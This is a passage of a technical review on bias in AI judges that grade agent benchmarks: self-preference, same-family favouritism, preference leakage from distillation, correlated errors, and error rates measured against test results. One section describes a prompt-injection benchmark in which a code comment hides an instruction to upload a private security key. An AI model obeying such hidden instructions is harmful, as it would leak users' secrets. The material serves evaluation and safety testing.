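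A judge that penalised overclaiming heavily would give both OpenAI models relatively high scores and Opus a low one, even if it could not tell which model had done the work. OpenAI might have trained its models to avoid overclaiming, and the same training might make them severe about it as judges. This is conjecture, but if it were true, and the overclaiming were real and serious, Sol would have scored Opus correctly and Grok and Qwen would have been too lenient.

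The tags don't show which of these explanations is right, because Sol was one of the three judges that assigned them. The judges' working habits are also inconclusive. Sol opened the fewest files per assessment (3.65, against 4.12 for Qwen and 4.22 for Grok) and reported the most confidence in its scores, which might mean that it was careless or that it needed fewer files to find the faults.

Grok and Qwen agree with each other against Sol, but they could share a mistake about Opus, and no human scored any of the runs. The scores show that Sol grades itself and Luna differently from their rivals, but not whether Opus deserved about 6.4 or about 8.2.

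### Small effects in tests of agents' safety

A larger test found a much smaller effect. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads during its work. In one example, the attacker hides an instruction to upload a private security key in a source code comment. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the 19 models tested, read the record of each run and decided whether the hidden instruction had influenced what the agent did.

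As a check, Nguyen and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the same 2,996 runs. GPT-4o-mini judged agents from its own family to be compromised 1.0 percentage point less often than the other two judges did on average, and other agents 1.5 points more often. The gap between these two figures, calculated before rounding, is 2.4 points in favour of its own family. They give no confidence interval for this gap.

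Much of the disagreement between the vendors' judges could be ordinary inconsistency. Any two of the three judges gave the same verdict on 93.5% to 94.8% of runs. When GPT-4o-mini judged a separate sample of 388 runs a second time, it gave the same verdict as before on only 90.2%.

A bias of 2.4 points has little effect on most of the ranking, since the share of successful attacks ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% across models, but it could matter where models are close. GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 both had a rate of 8.4%, so a correction of that size would make Claude look safer than GPT-5 Nano. But a program that looked for concrete traces of an attack, such as stolen files or changed credentials, gave rates of 5.6% for GPT-5 Nano and 8.6% for Claude. This shows why an average family effect is a poor basis for correcting one model's score, though it doesn't prove that the judge was fair to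 both models, because the program and the judge measure somewhat different things.

GPT-4o-mini showed little family preference but judged poorly, a larger fault that a check for favouritism alone would have missed. Three people labelled 219 of the runs without seeing any judge's verdict. GPT-4o-mini missed 24 of the 60 runs in which they found that the agent had complied with the attack. Its agreement with the human verdicts was 0.53 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.92 for a majority vote of the three AI judges. Nearly half the sample came from runs on which the judges had disagreed, so GPT-4o-mini would probably do better on ordinary runs.

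*AURA-Eval* also found little sign of favouritism. It stops a recorded run at a risky moment and prompts a model for its next thought and action, which three judges label safe or unsafe by majority vote. For the four models related to one of the judges, replacing that judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed the safe rate by at most 2.0 percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals for all four changes included zero.

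That result is reassuring about the panel but is weaker evidence about its individual judges. Replacing one of the three judges can change the panel's verdict only when the other two disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20% of actions, and on those the related judge votes "safe" 10 percentage points more often than its replacement would. The model's final safe rate would then change by only 2 percentage points.

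The replacement judge may also be stricter or more lenient than the original. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro were more lenient in general, that could offset the loss of the original judge's favouritism towards related models, and the test would find no change. Replacing the judge in the same way for models from unrelated vendors would show whether this had happened.

*AURA-Eval* compares its 2.0-point shift with the 12.9-point gap between the closest groups of leading general-purpose models and other, open-weight models, which anyone can download. Favouritism of 2 points couldn't close that gap. But in scenarios where the agent could fulfil the request safely, the leading models' unsafe rates all lay between 5.4% and 7.4%, so a 2-point shift there would be as large as the whole range. The test therefore supports the benchmark's comparison between groups of models much better than any ranking within the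 leading group.

### Re-judging when one model writes every answer

Li (2026), in *User as Code*, compared seven ways of giving an AI agent a memory of its user. Google's Gemini 3 Flash both wrote and judged the answers for all seven systems. Because of the risk of bias, Li had Claude Opus 4.7 judge all 7,700 answers again, and the ranking of the systems stayed the same on both benchmarks.

The judges' agreement on individual answers was near-perfect only on LongMemEval, where many answers are phrases taken directly from the earlier conversations. Kappa for the seven systems was between 0.89 and 0.97 on that benchmark, compared with 0.74 to 0.84 on LOCOMO. Claude also scored every system 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points lower than Gemini did on LOCOMO, but their scores differed by at most 1.6 points on LongMemEval.

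Claude may have given lower scores than Gemini either because Gemini favoured its own answers or because Claude is stricter with all answers. The data cannot separate these explanations, because Gemini wrote every answer in the comparison. This may not matter much for Li's purpose, since favouritism towards Gemini would help all seven systems and would change their order only if it helped some more than others. The stable ranking is therefore good evidence about the memory systems, but weak evidence that Gemini could fairly judge its own answers against Claude's.

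*Mind the Gap*, the evaluation of documentation agents, has the same limitation. One model generates all the work, so if the fourth judge, which comes from the same developer, scored it more leniently than the panel of three, the judge could be favouring its developer's model or could be lenient in general. Adding a second agent built on another developer's model would let the researchers distinguish between these explanations.

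### Why the size of the effect varies

These studies differ in how much the judge has to decide for itself, and a judge with less to decide may have less room for favouritism. A K-Bench judge scores open-ended scientific work without a reference answer. Li's judge sees the correct answer and decides whether the system's answer has the same content. In *AURA-Eval*, the judge of an action's safety gets a written explanation of the risk the agent should avoid.

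Li's results give some support to the first half of this idea. The judges and systems were the same on both benchmarks, and the judges agreed more where the answers were easier to match with the correct ones. But judges can agree without being fair, and two other results count against discretion as a full explanation. Grok graded the same runs as Sol with the same rubric and showed almost no self-preference. In the coding experiment, whether a program passed a test was a matter of fact, yet GPT-5 marked its own failing programs as passing far more often than those of unrelated models.

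GPT-5 didn't see the test result, however, and had to work out for itself whether the code would pass. Having a correct answer to a task may not protect a judge from bias unless the judge can see that answer. An evaluator could test this by having the same judge grade the same runs with and without the reference answer, but none of these agent benchmarks included this comparison.

The type of task may also matter. In the prompt-injection test, the judge mainly had to determine what an agent did. In K-Bench, it also had to assess explanations, reports and figures, where a shared style could influence it. The same-family preference in *GAUGE*'s customer-service scores also fits this pattern. This explanation is conjecture, since the studies also used different judges and scales.

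K-Bench could better test whether discretion drives self-preference. If it does, Sol's self-preference should be largest for scientific accuracy and honesty, where judges disagreed most. If style drives self-preference instead, it should be larger for communication, where they disagreed least. Brueckner and colleagues report self-preference only for the overall score, but they plan to release the scores for each dimension, which would let others calculate it separately for each one.

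The choice of judge could also explain much of the spread. GPT-4o-mini is small and old by 2026 standards, and in the experiments with answer keys, more capable judges showed more unearned self-preference. Its 2.4 points may be a poor guide to how a current OpenAI model would judge the same runs.

Some tests are also too small to find a modest bias. Suppose two judges, or two versions of a panel, give pass-or-fail verdicts on the same *n* runs and disagree on a share *d* of them. When the difference between their pass rates is small, its 95% confidence interval extends about

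$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

on either side. With 200 runs and disagreement on 10% of them, that is 4.4 percentage points, so a real bias of 2 points would usually go unnoticed. With 1,000 runs it is about 2 points, which is still barely enough. A comparison between related and unrelated agents needs even more runs, because both differences are uncertain.

*Mr.LHDR* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) has even tighter limits. It tests research agents on 102 questions, each with a short answer, such as a name or a year, and a checklist of the facts an agent must establish on the way, 12 on average. GPT-5.5 had the highest share of correct final answers, at 43.1%. With so few questions, a 95% interval for that score extends almost 10 points either way.

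Guo and colleagues report that robustness analyses of the judge support their main findings, but those findings are broad. One is that agents often reach the right answer without stating every step correctly. GPT-5.5 gave a fully correct response, including the steps, to only 34.3% of the questions. They don't treat the exact ranking as established, because the confidence intervals of many neighbouring systems overlap. A judge could favour one vendor by a few points without changing any of these conclusions, so the robustness analyses provide little evidence about whether it did.

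A null result is therefore most useful when the evaluator also reports how large a bias the test could have missed and how that compares with the gaps in the ranking. By that standard, K-Bench's effect is hard to attribute to noise. The calculated self-preference is about twice the lead it may have influenced, and Sol scored Opus 1.82 points below the other judges' average over 178 runs. But each judge scored each run only once, and Brueckner and colleagues give no interval for the self-preference figures.

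### Where human labels would help most

Rescoring the same agent runs with another vendor's judge shows how much a result depends on the judge. Without reference labels, the comparison can't show which judge is right, if any.

Evaluators with a limited budget for experts can use the disagreements to decide which runs the experts should grade. In K-Bench, two of the three judges accepted about 90 of Opus's 178 runs while the third rejected them. The same happened with about 27 of Sol's runs. Scientists could grade these runs without knowing which model produced them or how the judges had voted. If they rejected most of the disputed Opus runs, Sol's strict grading would look justified. If they accepted most of them and found Sol's accepted work no better, the evidence of favouritism would be much stronger.

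They would also need to grade a random sample of the runs on which all three judges agreed. Otherwise the labels could show which judge was right in the disputes, but not how often all three judges had accepted bad work.

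## Shared ancestry and shared mistakes across vendors

A judge from a different vendor isn't necessarily independent. When judges from three vendors all accept the same bad run, their mistake may have a common source. One vendor may have built its model on another's or trained it on another's outputs. Even models with no known connection make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict.

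### What counts as related

A judge can be related to an agent's model in at least five ways, and a ban on same-vendor judges covers only the first three:

| Relationship | Documented case | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-5.2 judging an agent that runs on GPT-5.2, in *TraderBench* | Yes |
| Same family | gpt-5.6-sol judging gpt-5.6-luna, in K-Bench | Yes |
| Same vendor, different family | Google's Gemini and Gemma models | Yes |
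| Same base model, different vendor | DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama | No |
| Trained on another vendor's outputs | Vicuna, an open model trained on conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT | No |

A base model is the network a developer starts from before further training. Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The R1-Distill models have both kinds of ancestry, because DeepSeek trained base models from Alibaba and Meta on text from its own R1.

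The base model may leave a clearer trace in a distilled model than the teacher does. *TokenPrint* (2026), a method for tracing where models come from, compared five R1-Distill models with 33 candidates and ranked the true base first or second every time. A separate test for DeepSeek's influence as a teacher could not distinguish the students from other Chinese labs' models. This test was weaker because it had only 13 models and could use only DeepSeek-V3's public interface.

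How two models are related doesn't determine whether one will favour the other. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but marked down those of the older GPT-4 by 7.0. GPT-5 favoured the same GPT-4 answers by 11.0 points. A judge can also favour another vendor's model. When Koyama and colleagues had models score image captions, DeepSeek-VL2 favoured GPT-4o's captions as well as its own.

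### Students that take after their teachers

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours models trained on its answers. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both teachers and judges. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained three copies each of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, one on each teacher's answers. They started from versions without instruction training because that training might already have included other models' outputs.

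The students answered questions from two public benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805). For each pair of students, the two teachers judged which one had answered better. If $W_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons that teacher *i*'s student wins according to judge *j*, and $A_i$ is the average of the two judges' figures for that student, the leakage score is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

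In one comparison on AlpacaEval, GPT-4o and Gemini each picked their own student as the overall winner. GPT-4o gave its student a win rate of 55.1%, while Gemini gave the same student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2%, which is 16.9% above that student's average. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%.

These are the scores averaged over both benchmarks:

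| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Within each pair, the students differed only in which model had taught them, so the training data must have caused the judges' disagreement. This is stronger causal evidence than most studies of family preference offer. But the score compares two judges, so it can't show which is biased. Every large score involves Gemini. Li and colleagues also had three people compare answers to 100 of the questions, and measured against those human judgments, Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least.

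The scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama show that the two judges divided the wins in much the same way. This would also happen if they had the same tastes, so the scores don't prove that either judge was fair.

Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

- When the judge had written the data itself, the score was 23.6%.
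- When a student of the judge had written the data for a new student, it was 19.3% with the same prompts and 22.3% with different ones.
- When a close relative of the judge had written the data, it was 8.9%. For example, GPT-4-turbo judged a student of GPT-4o.
- When an older relative judged, such as GPT-3.5-turbo, it was 2.8%.

So a student two steps removed from the judge's own text benefited more than one taught by the judge's close relative. In the two-step case, a Mistral model wrote the training data, and an evaluator would have seen no sign of the connection in that model's name. But the score for the older relatives may be low because they were weaker judges, since more random verdicts would also have lowered it.

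The score also depended on how the students learned from the teacher. It was 23.6% when they learned to copy the teacher's text, 5.2% when they learned from its choices between pairs of answers, and −2.7% when they only saw a few of its answers as examples in the prompt. When Li and colleagues mixed the teacher's text with other data, the score rose with the share of teacher text, and they found no safe level.

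The judges mostly couldn't tell which answers came from their own students. Given pairs of answers, GPT-4o picked out its student's answer 52.0% of the time, about the same as guessing. A small program trained to tell the three teachers' students apart was 82.4% accurate, so the answers carried a recognisable style. In a repeat with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove that style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. This fits the earlier finding that judges tend to prefer familiar text.

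An agent trained on the judge's outputs can therefore gain an advantage even if it comes from a different vendor. The size of this advantage is unknown for current agents. Li and colleagues tested small student models that learned from a single teacher, and found that the smaller students benefited most. Their evidence from real rankings is limited. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote, but the two rankings also use different questions.

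*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, a later study that evaluated a dental hygiene coach, looked for the same effect and didn't find it. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all the training data for student models built on IBM's Granite and Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers trained each model on 1,000, 2,000 and 3,800 examples and checked whether a judge related to Claude became relatively more generous as the amount grew. No judge met their criterion for bias. The test would miss an advantage that had fully developed by 1,000 examples, and it used only 200 scenarios, so it is weak evidence against leakage.

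### How common is training on rivals' outputs?

Few vendors disclose their training data, so the strongest evidence comes from what developers have said about their own models. Vicuna's and DeepSeek's developers published how they trained theirs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, was vaguer in court. According to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI's Models*, a lawyer for OpenAI asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Musk replied that AI companies generally do this and, when pressed, answered "Partly."

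Independent researchers are also starting to find traces of distillation. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) found that identifying a teacher from the student alone is very hard, but feasible with an earlier version of the student, because researchers can see which model's outputs the newer version has moved towards. In controlled tests with one teacher, the method was almost always right. It also produced evidence of possible distillation involving Alibaba's QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

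*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether AI models can identify the author of a text. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised text from several labs' earlier models but mistook text from their newest ones for Claude's or GPT's. The models tested mostly attributed MiniMax M2.5's text to Claude. Distillation would explain this, but so might training on a web full of text by Claude and GPT. The cause may matter little when choosing a judge, because a judge that favours a familiar style could do so in either case.

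The largest claims are accusations made by competitors of the accused companies. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic also called distillation a legitimate and widely used method, noting that labs routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reported that OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

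The NSA, CISA and FBI made broader claims in September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. Their advisory names six Chinese developers and lists the American models that each supposedly used. For example, it states that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. The advisory's details can't all be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, and the two American models weren't available until August 2025 or later.

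These claims matter for K-Bench because its only outside judge is Alibaba's qwen3.8-max. The agencies allege that Alibaba distilled several Claude models, and according to *Frontier models need only one text*, Anthropic alleges that this continued through Qwen3.7. If the distillation happened and its effects carried over to qwen3.8-max, the outside judge learned partly from Anthropic's models, and it ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first.

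There is no evidence that this affected the result. Grok also ranked Opus above OpenAI's Sol, by a slightly larger margin, even though Musk's testimony connects Grok to OpenAI. But the absence of Qwen's vendor from the table does not by itself make Qwen neutral.

### The same mistakes without a known connection

Related models may also make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and two judges would also get 80 right. Neither judge has an answer key, so each passes an answer if it would have given the same one.

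| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's 20 wrong answers that the judge would also have given | 16 | 1 |
| Agent's 80 right answers that the judge would also have given | 76 | 64 |
| Agent's score | 92 | 65 |

The judges are equally accurate, but judge A misses 16 of the agent's 20 mistakes and judge B misses one. Judge B also rejects 16 correct answers, so it scores the agent too low. A second agent is just as accurate as the first, but its mistakes are unrelated to either judge's. Both judges would give it about 65. Judge B correctly rates the two agents as equal, while judge A puts the first one 27 points ahead even though it favours neither.

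*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often models give the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% for random choice.

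Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Some shared "errors" may also be correct answers to questions with a faulty answer key. Comparing pairs of models is therefore more informative than looking at the averages.

On the first leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs of similar accuracy. Two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average did so about 13.5 points more often than two average ones, a much larger difference. On the second leaderboard, a shared company added 6.6 points, a shared base architecture 7.6, and higher accuracy in both models about 5. Sharing a vendor therefore helps predict shared mistakes, but how much depends on the models.

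A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A rule based only on vendor names would let either model judge the other.

### Similarity and judges' scores

Goel, Strüber and colleagues turned this kind of overlap into a measure of similarity, and tested whether it predicts what judges do. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define it as

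$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would if their mistakes were unrelated. A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than expected by chance given their accuracy, and 1 is the maximum. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to each option, but the metric can also be computed from single answers.

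In the example above, two unrelated models with 80% accuracy would both be right on 64% of questions and would give the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.653. Judge A agrees with the agent on 92% of questions, so its similarity is (0.92 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.77. Judge B's similarity is about zero.

Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models. The models answered 8,707 hard questions twice, once with the options shown and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate how similar the models were to the judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84.

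Better models might both resemble a good judge more and deserve higher scores. After controlling for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity to the judge and score fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was 10 percentage points more accurate when the options were shown. The pattern also held across families, so leaving the judge out of a ranking doesn't remove it.

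The result can occur without favouritism, as the example of judge A shows. It also doesn't prove that similarity causes the high scores. To test that, researchers would have to make a model less similar without making it worse, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

Their most worrying finding for cross-vendor judging is that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

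Those models are old, but newer work has similar findings. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that errors were more strongly related among accurate frontier judges, including judges from different providers. This limits how much information a panel can add. The ten main judges in that study provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that nine judges provided about as much as two.

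Shared ancestry may not be the main reason judges from different vendors make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with specialised grading models and found that both kinds tended to make the same errors. Moving to each vendor's more expensive models didn't help. The causes could include similar training, overly literal reading of the rubric, unwritten grading conventions, a tendency to avoid giving top marks, or disagreement among the human raters who set the standard. The data couldn't show which of these was responsible. If the cause is an unclear rubric, rewriting it would help more than changing the judge's vendor.

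### Why evaluators still go by the vendor's name

A rule based on measured similarity would bar a judge whose mistakes overlap too much with an agent's, whoever made the two models. To apply it, an evaluator would need:

- questions with known answers that resemble the benchmark's tasks, answered by every judge and every agent;
- enough questions to compare mistakes, since two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate would both be wrong on only about 10 in 1,000;
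- a limit for how much similarity is too much, which nobody has established;
- a minimum accuracy for judges, because weaker judges tend to be less similar to strong agents and the rule would otherwise select them;
- new measurements whenever a vendor releases a model.

The first requirement is the hardest for agent benchmarks to meet. Goel and colleagues' measure works on multiple-choice questions, and they had no equivalent for free text, let alone for a run with dozens of steps and several files. The measure also covers only shared mistakes. A student that has picked up the judge's style may benefit even if the two make different errors, so the rule would need a second measure for style.

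An evaluator with labelled runs from the benchmark could measure the judge's errors separately for each agent instead of relying on the judge's similarity to the agents, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends.

Tracing models' ancestry instead of measuring their similarity would require training records that vendors rarely publish. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) used different judges for training and evaluation and calls its design leakage-free, but acknowledges that this describes the experiment and not the data on which the models were originally trained. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal and colleagues count models as related if they share a family name, but add that most models are probably related to some degree and that how to measure this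 is an open question.

The vendor's name, by contrast, is public and easy to check. Evaluators can apply a rule based on it before they see any results, which makes it hard to change the choice of judge afterwards. Such a rule also addresses the vendor's conflict of interest, which doesn't depend on how similar two models are. The name is a crude guide to shared style and mistakes, but evaluators can easily improve on it by also reporting each judge's base model and any teacher models its developer has disclosed.

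## Judges checked against test results and expert labels

An evaluator with a reference label for every run can directly measure how often a judge misgrades a particular agent, which can be inferred only a little from a vendor's name. The measurement uses two rates. True acceptance is the share of good runs that the judge passes, and false acceptance is the share of bad runs that it passes. True acceptance minus false acceptance, *J*, measures how well the judge separates good work from bad. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad runs at the same rate.

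Both rates can differ between agents, even when the judge stays the same and no model grades its own vendor's work. Studies of coding, web and customer-service agents have found such differences, some large enough to mislead anyone comparing two agents of similar quality.

### How a better agent can get a lower score

Suppose a company replaces an old agent, *o*, with a new one, *n*, and the same judge grades both. By the earlier formula for a measured pass rate, the judge passes a share *q* = *pT* + (1 − *p*)*F* of an agent's runs, where *p* is the agent's true success rate and *T* and *F* are the judge's true and false acceptance for that agent. Subtracting the old agent's *q* from the new agent's gives

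$$q_n - q_o = J_o\,(p_n - p_o) + \left[(T_n - T_o)\,p_n + (F_n - F_o)(1-p_n)\right]$$

The first term is the true gain multiplied by the judge's *J* for the old agent, so an imperfect judge makes the gain look smaller. The term in square brackets is the effect of changes in the judge's error rates. It can be positive or negative, and it doesn't shrink when the two agents are close in quality.

In this example, the new agent's failures are easier to spot:

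| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| True success | 60% | 63% |
| True acceptance | 90% | 90% |
| False acceptance | 30% | 22% |
| Success according to the judge | 66.0% | 64.8% |

The old agent's *J* is 0.6, so the true gain of 3 points adds 1.8 points to the judged score. The 8-point fall in false acceptance applies to the 37% of runs that the new agent fails, which subtracts 3.0 points. The better agent therefore scores 1.2 points lower, even though the judge has become more accurate and is not grading its own work. If false acceptance had risen to 38% instead, the judged score would have risen by 4.8 points.

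The same formula applies to two rival vendors' agents, where favouritism is only one of the reasons why a judge's error rates might differ.

### Thirty-five coding agents

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, uses this formula, a version of one long known in statistics, to study real upgrades. The agents were 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, which runs a repository's tests on each repair. All 35 used versions of the same simple agent software, mini-SWE-agent, with different models and settings. For each of 250 bugs, the judge saw the repository's name, the bug report and the agent's patch (its proposed code change), and decided whether the patch fixed the bug. It could not run the code or see the tests.

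Li planned to use four judges from three vendors, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts after about seven-eighths of the patches. The main results therefore come from two OpenAI judges and one Google judge:

| Judge | Median true acceptance | Median false acceptance | Range of false acceptance across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.4% | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% |
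| GPT-5 mini | 86.9% | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 77.8% | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% |

For a typical agent, two of the judges passed about two-thirds of the patches that failed the tests. The ranges are wide partly because different agents fail on different bugs. To allow for this, Li compared each agent's failed patches with other agents' failed patches for the same bug. All three judges still passed some agents' failed patches more often than others'.

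The judges passed a larger share of failures when the agent was better. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and its adjusted false acceptance ranged from 0.76 to 0.87 across judges. Adjusted false acceptance was 21 to 26 points higher for the better half of the agents than for the rest. True acceptance also rose with success rate, but more slowly, so *J* fell. This agrees with Pombal and colleagues' tests, which suggested that judges from every vendor tended to miss faults in GPT-5's code.

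Li later repeated the analysis with eight configurations of OpenHands, a different agent system, and found an even stronger correlation, averaging 0.94. The pattern therefore isn't limited to mini-SWE-agent. But the OpenHands agents worked on the same 250 bugs, so the repeat doesn't show that the pattern holds for other tasks.

The cause is unclear. Strong agents may write failed patches that look competent or that come close to a real solution. Li tried to test the second idea by looking at bugs that many other agents had solved, where a failed patch might more often be a near miss. But judges passed failed patches 38 to 48 points less often for bugs that all the other agents solved than for bugs that none of them solved. On web tasks, judges passed failures more often when more agents had solved the task, so the number of agents that solve a task doesn't reliably predict how hard its failures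 are to spot.

### Upgrades that only the judges could see

Before collecting any verdicts for the main analysis, Li chose 20 pairs of successive model versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. With three judges, this gave 60 comparisons, and in 32 of them the judge's errors differed detectably between the two versions. When Li simulated judges whose errors depended on the bug but not on the agent, only about 1% of comparisons showed a detectable difference.

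On average, the judges overstated the new version's gain by 2.8 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.2). In the formula, differences in the judges' errors between versions added about 6.8 points to the apparent gain, while the judges' limited ability to tell good patches from bad ones subtracted about 4 points.

In eight comparisons, the judge's verdicts showed a statistically significant improvement but the test results did not. The new version also did better on the tests in six of these eight, but by too little to rule out chance, so the judges were overconfident but not necessarily wrong. In three other comparisons, the judge missed an improvement that the tests detected.

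The change from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 is one of the clearest cases. The tests showed an improvement of 4.0 points (interval −1.2 to 8.9), while all three judges declared improvements of between 10 and 16 points. None of the judges came from Anthropic, so a ban on same-vendor judges would have allowed all three.

These errors did not make decisions worse overall. The real judges and the tests led to different conclusions in 11 of the 60 comparisons (18%). Li's simulated judges, whose errors did not depend on the agent, disagreed with the tests about 33% of the time. Such judges mostly miss real improvements, because they make every gain look smaller. The real judges missed fewer improvements but reported some that the tests did not support. They also ranked all the agents fairly well, with a Kendall correlation of 0.71 to 0.79 with the ranking by test results.

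### Same-vendor and other-vendor comparisons

Li does not report the coding results separately for judges that share a vendor with the agent, so the study can't show whether a shared vendor makes these errors worse. The published list of pairs allows a partial answer. Eight of the 20 pairs are OpenAI's, five are Anthropic's, one is Google's and six come from other vendors, so only 17 of the 60 comparisons involved a judge and agents from the same vendor. The judge's errors differed between versions in 32 comparisons. Even if those included all 17, the judge came from another vendor in at least 15 of them. When Gemini was the judge, at least 11 of the 12 such comparisons involved another vendor's agents.

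Comparing versions is also a poor way to detect favouritism. Both versions in each pair come from the same vendor, so if a judge gave that vendor's agents a constant bonus, most of it would cancel out. The bonus would remain in a ranking of agents from different vendors.

### Correcting a score with another agent's error rates

Evaluators sometimes correct a judge's score using error rates they have already measured. They label the old agent's runs, estimate the judge's true and false acceptance, and use these to work out the new agent's success rate:

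$$\hat{p}_n = \frac{q_n - F_o}{J_o}$$

In the example above, the correction gives (64.8 − 30)/0.6, or 58.1%, although the new agent succeeds on 63% of its runs. A true gain of 3 points therefore appears as a loss of 1.9, which is worse than the uncorrected loss of 1.2. Dividing by *J* restores the true gain to its full size, but it also enlarges the effect of the changed error rates.

On the coding pairs, the correction increased the average error from 3.8 points to 19.5 and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The judges' median *J* on these pairs was only 0.19 to 0.38, so dividing by it multiplied any mismatch between the agents by roughly three to five. Sampling noise explains some of this increase. For Li's simulated judges, the correction multiplied the average error by about 1.5 to 1.7, compared with 5.2 for the real judges. The increase also depends on the judge, and for Claude Opus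 5.5, on the patches it did grade, the error rose only from 3.5 points to 5.2.

This is a further reason to calculate a separate correction for each vendor's agent, from that agent's own labelled runs.

### A nine-point lead reversed

Li's second test used τ-bench, in which agents handle customer-service requests for an airline and an online shop. A program checks whether the agent left the database in the right state. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had each attempted 155 tasks four times, and all four planned judges graded every conversation.

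On the shop tasks, Claude succeeded 71.1% of the time and GPT-4o 62.0%, a gap of nine points. Three judges also put Claude ahead, by 11 to 21 points. GPT-6 Sol put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points (interval 11.8 to 24.1), so a company relying on that judge would have been confident in choosing the worse agent.

Li found that differences in how often agents broke a policy rule could explain why an OpenAI judge reversed a ranking in favour of an OpenAI agent, which otherwise looks like favouritism. The written policy for these tasks tells agents not to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. The database check ignores this rule, but the judge's instructions asked whether the agent had followed the policy. Claude broke the rule in every conversation, and an average of 7.4 times in its successful shop conversations. GPT-4o broke it in only 43% of its successful shop conversations.

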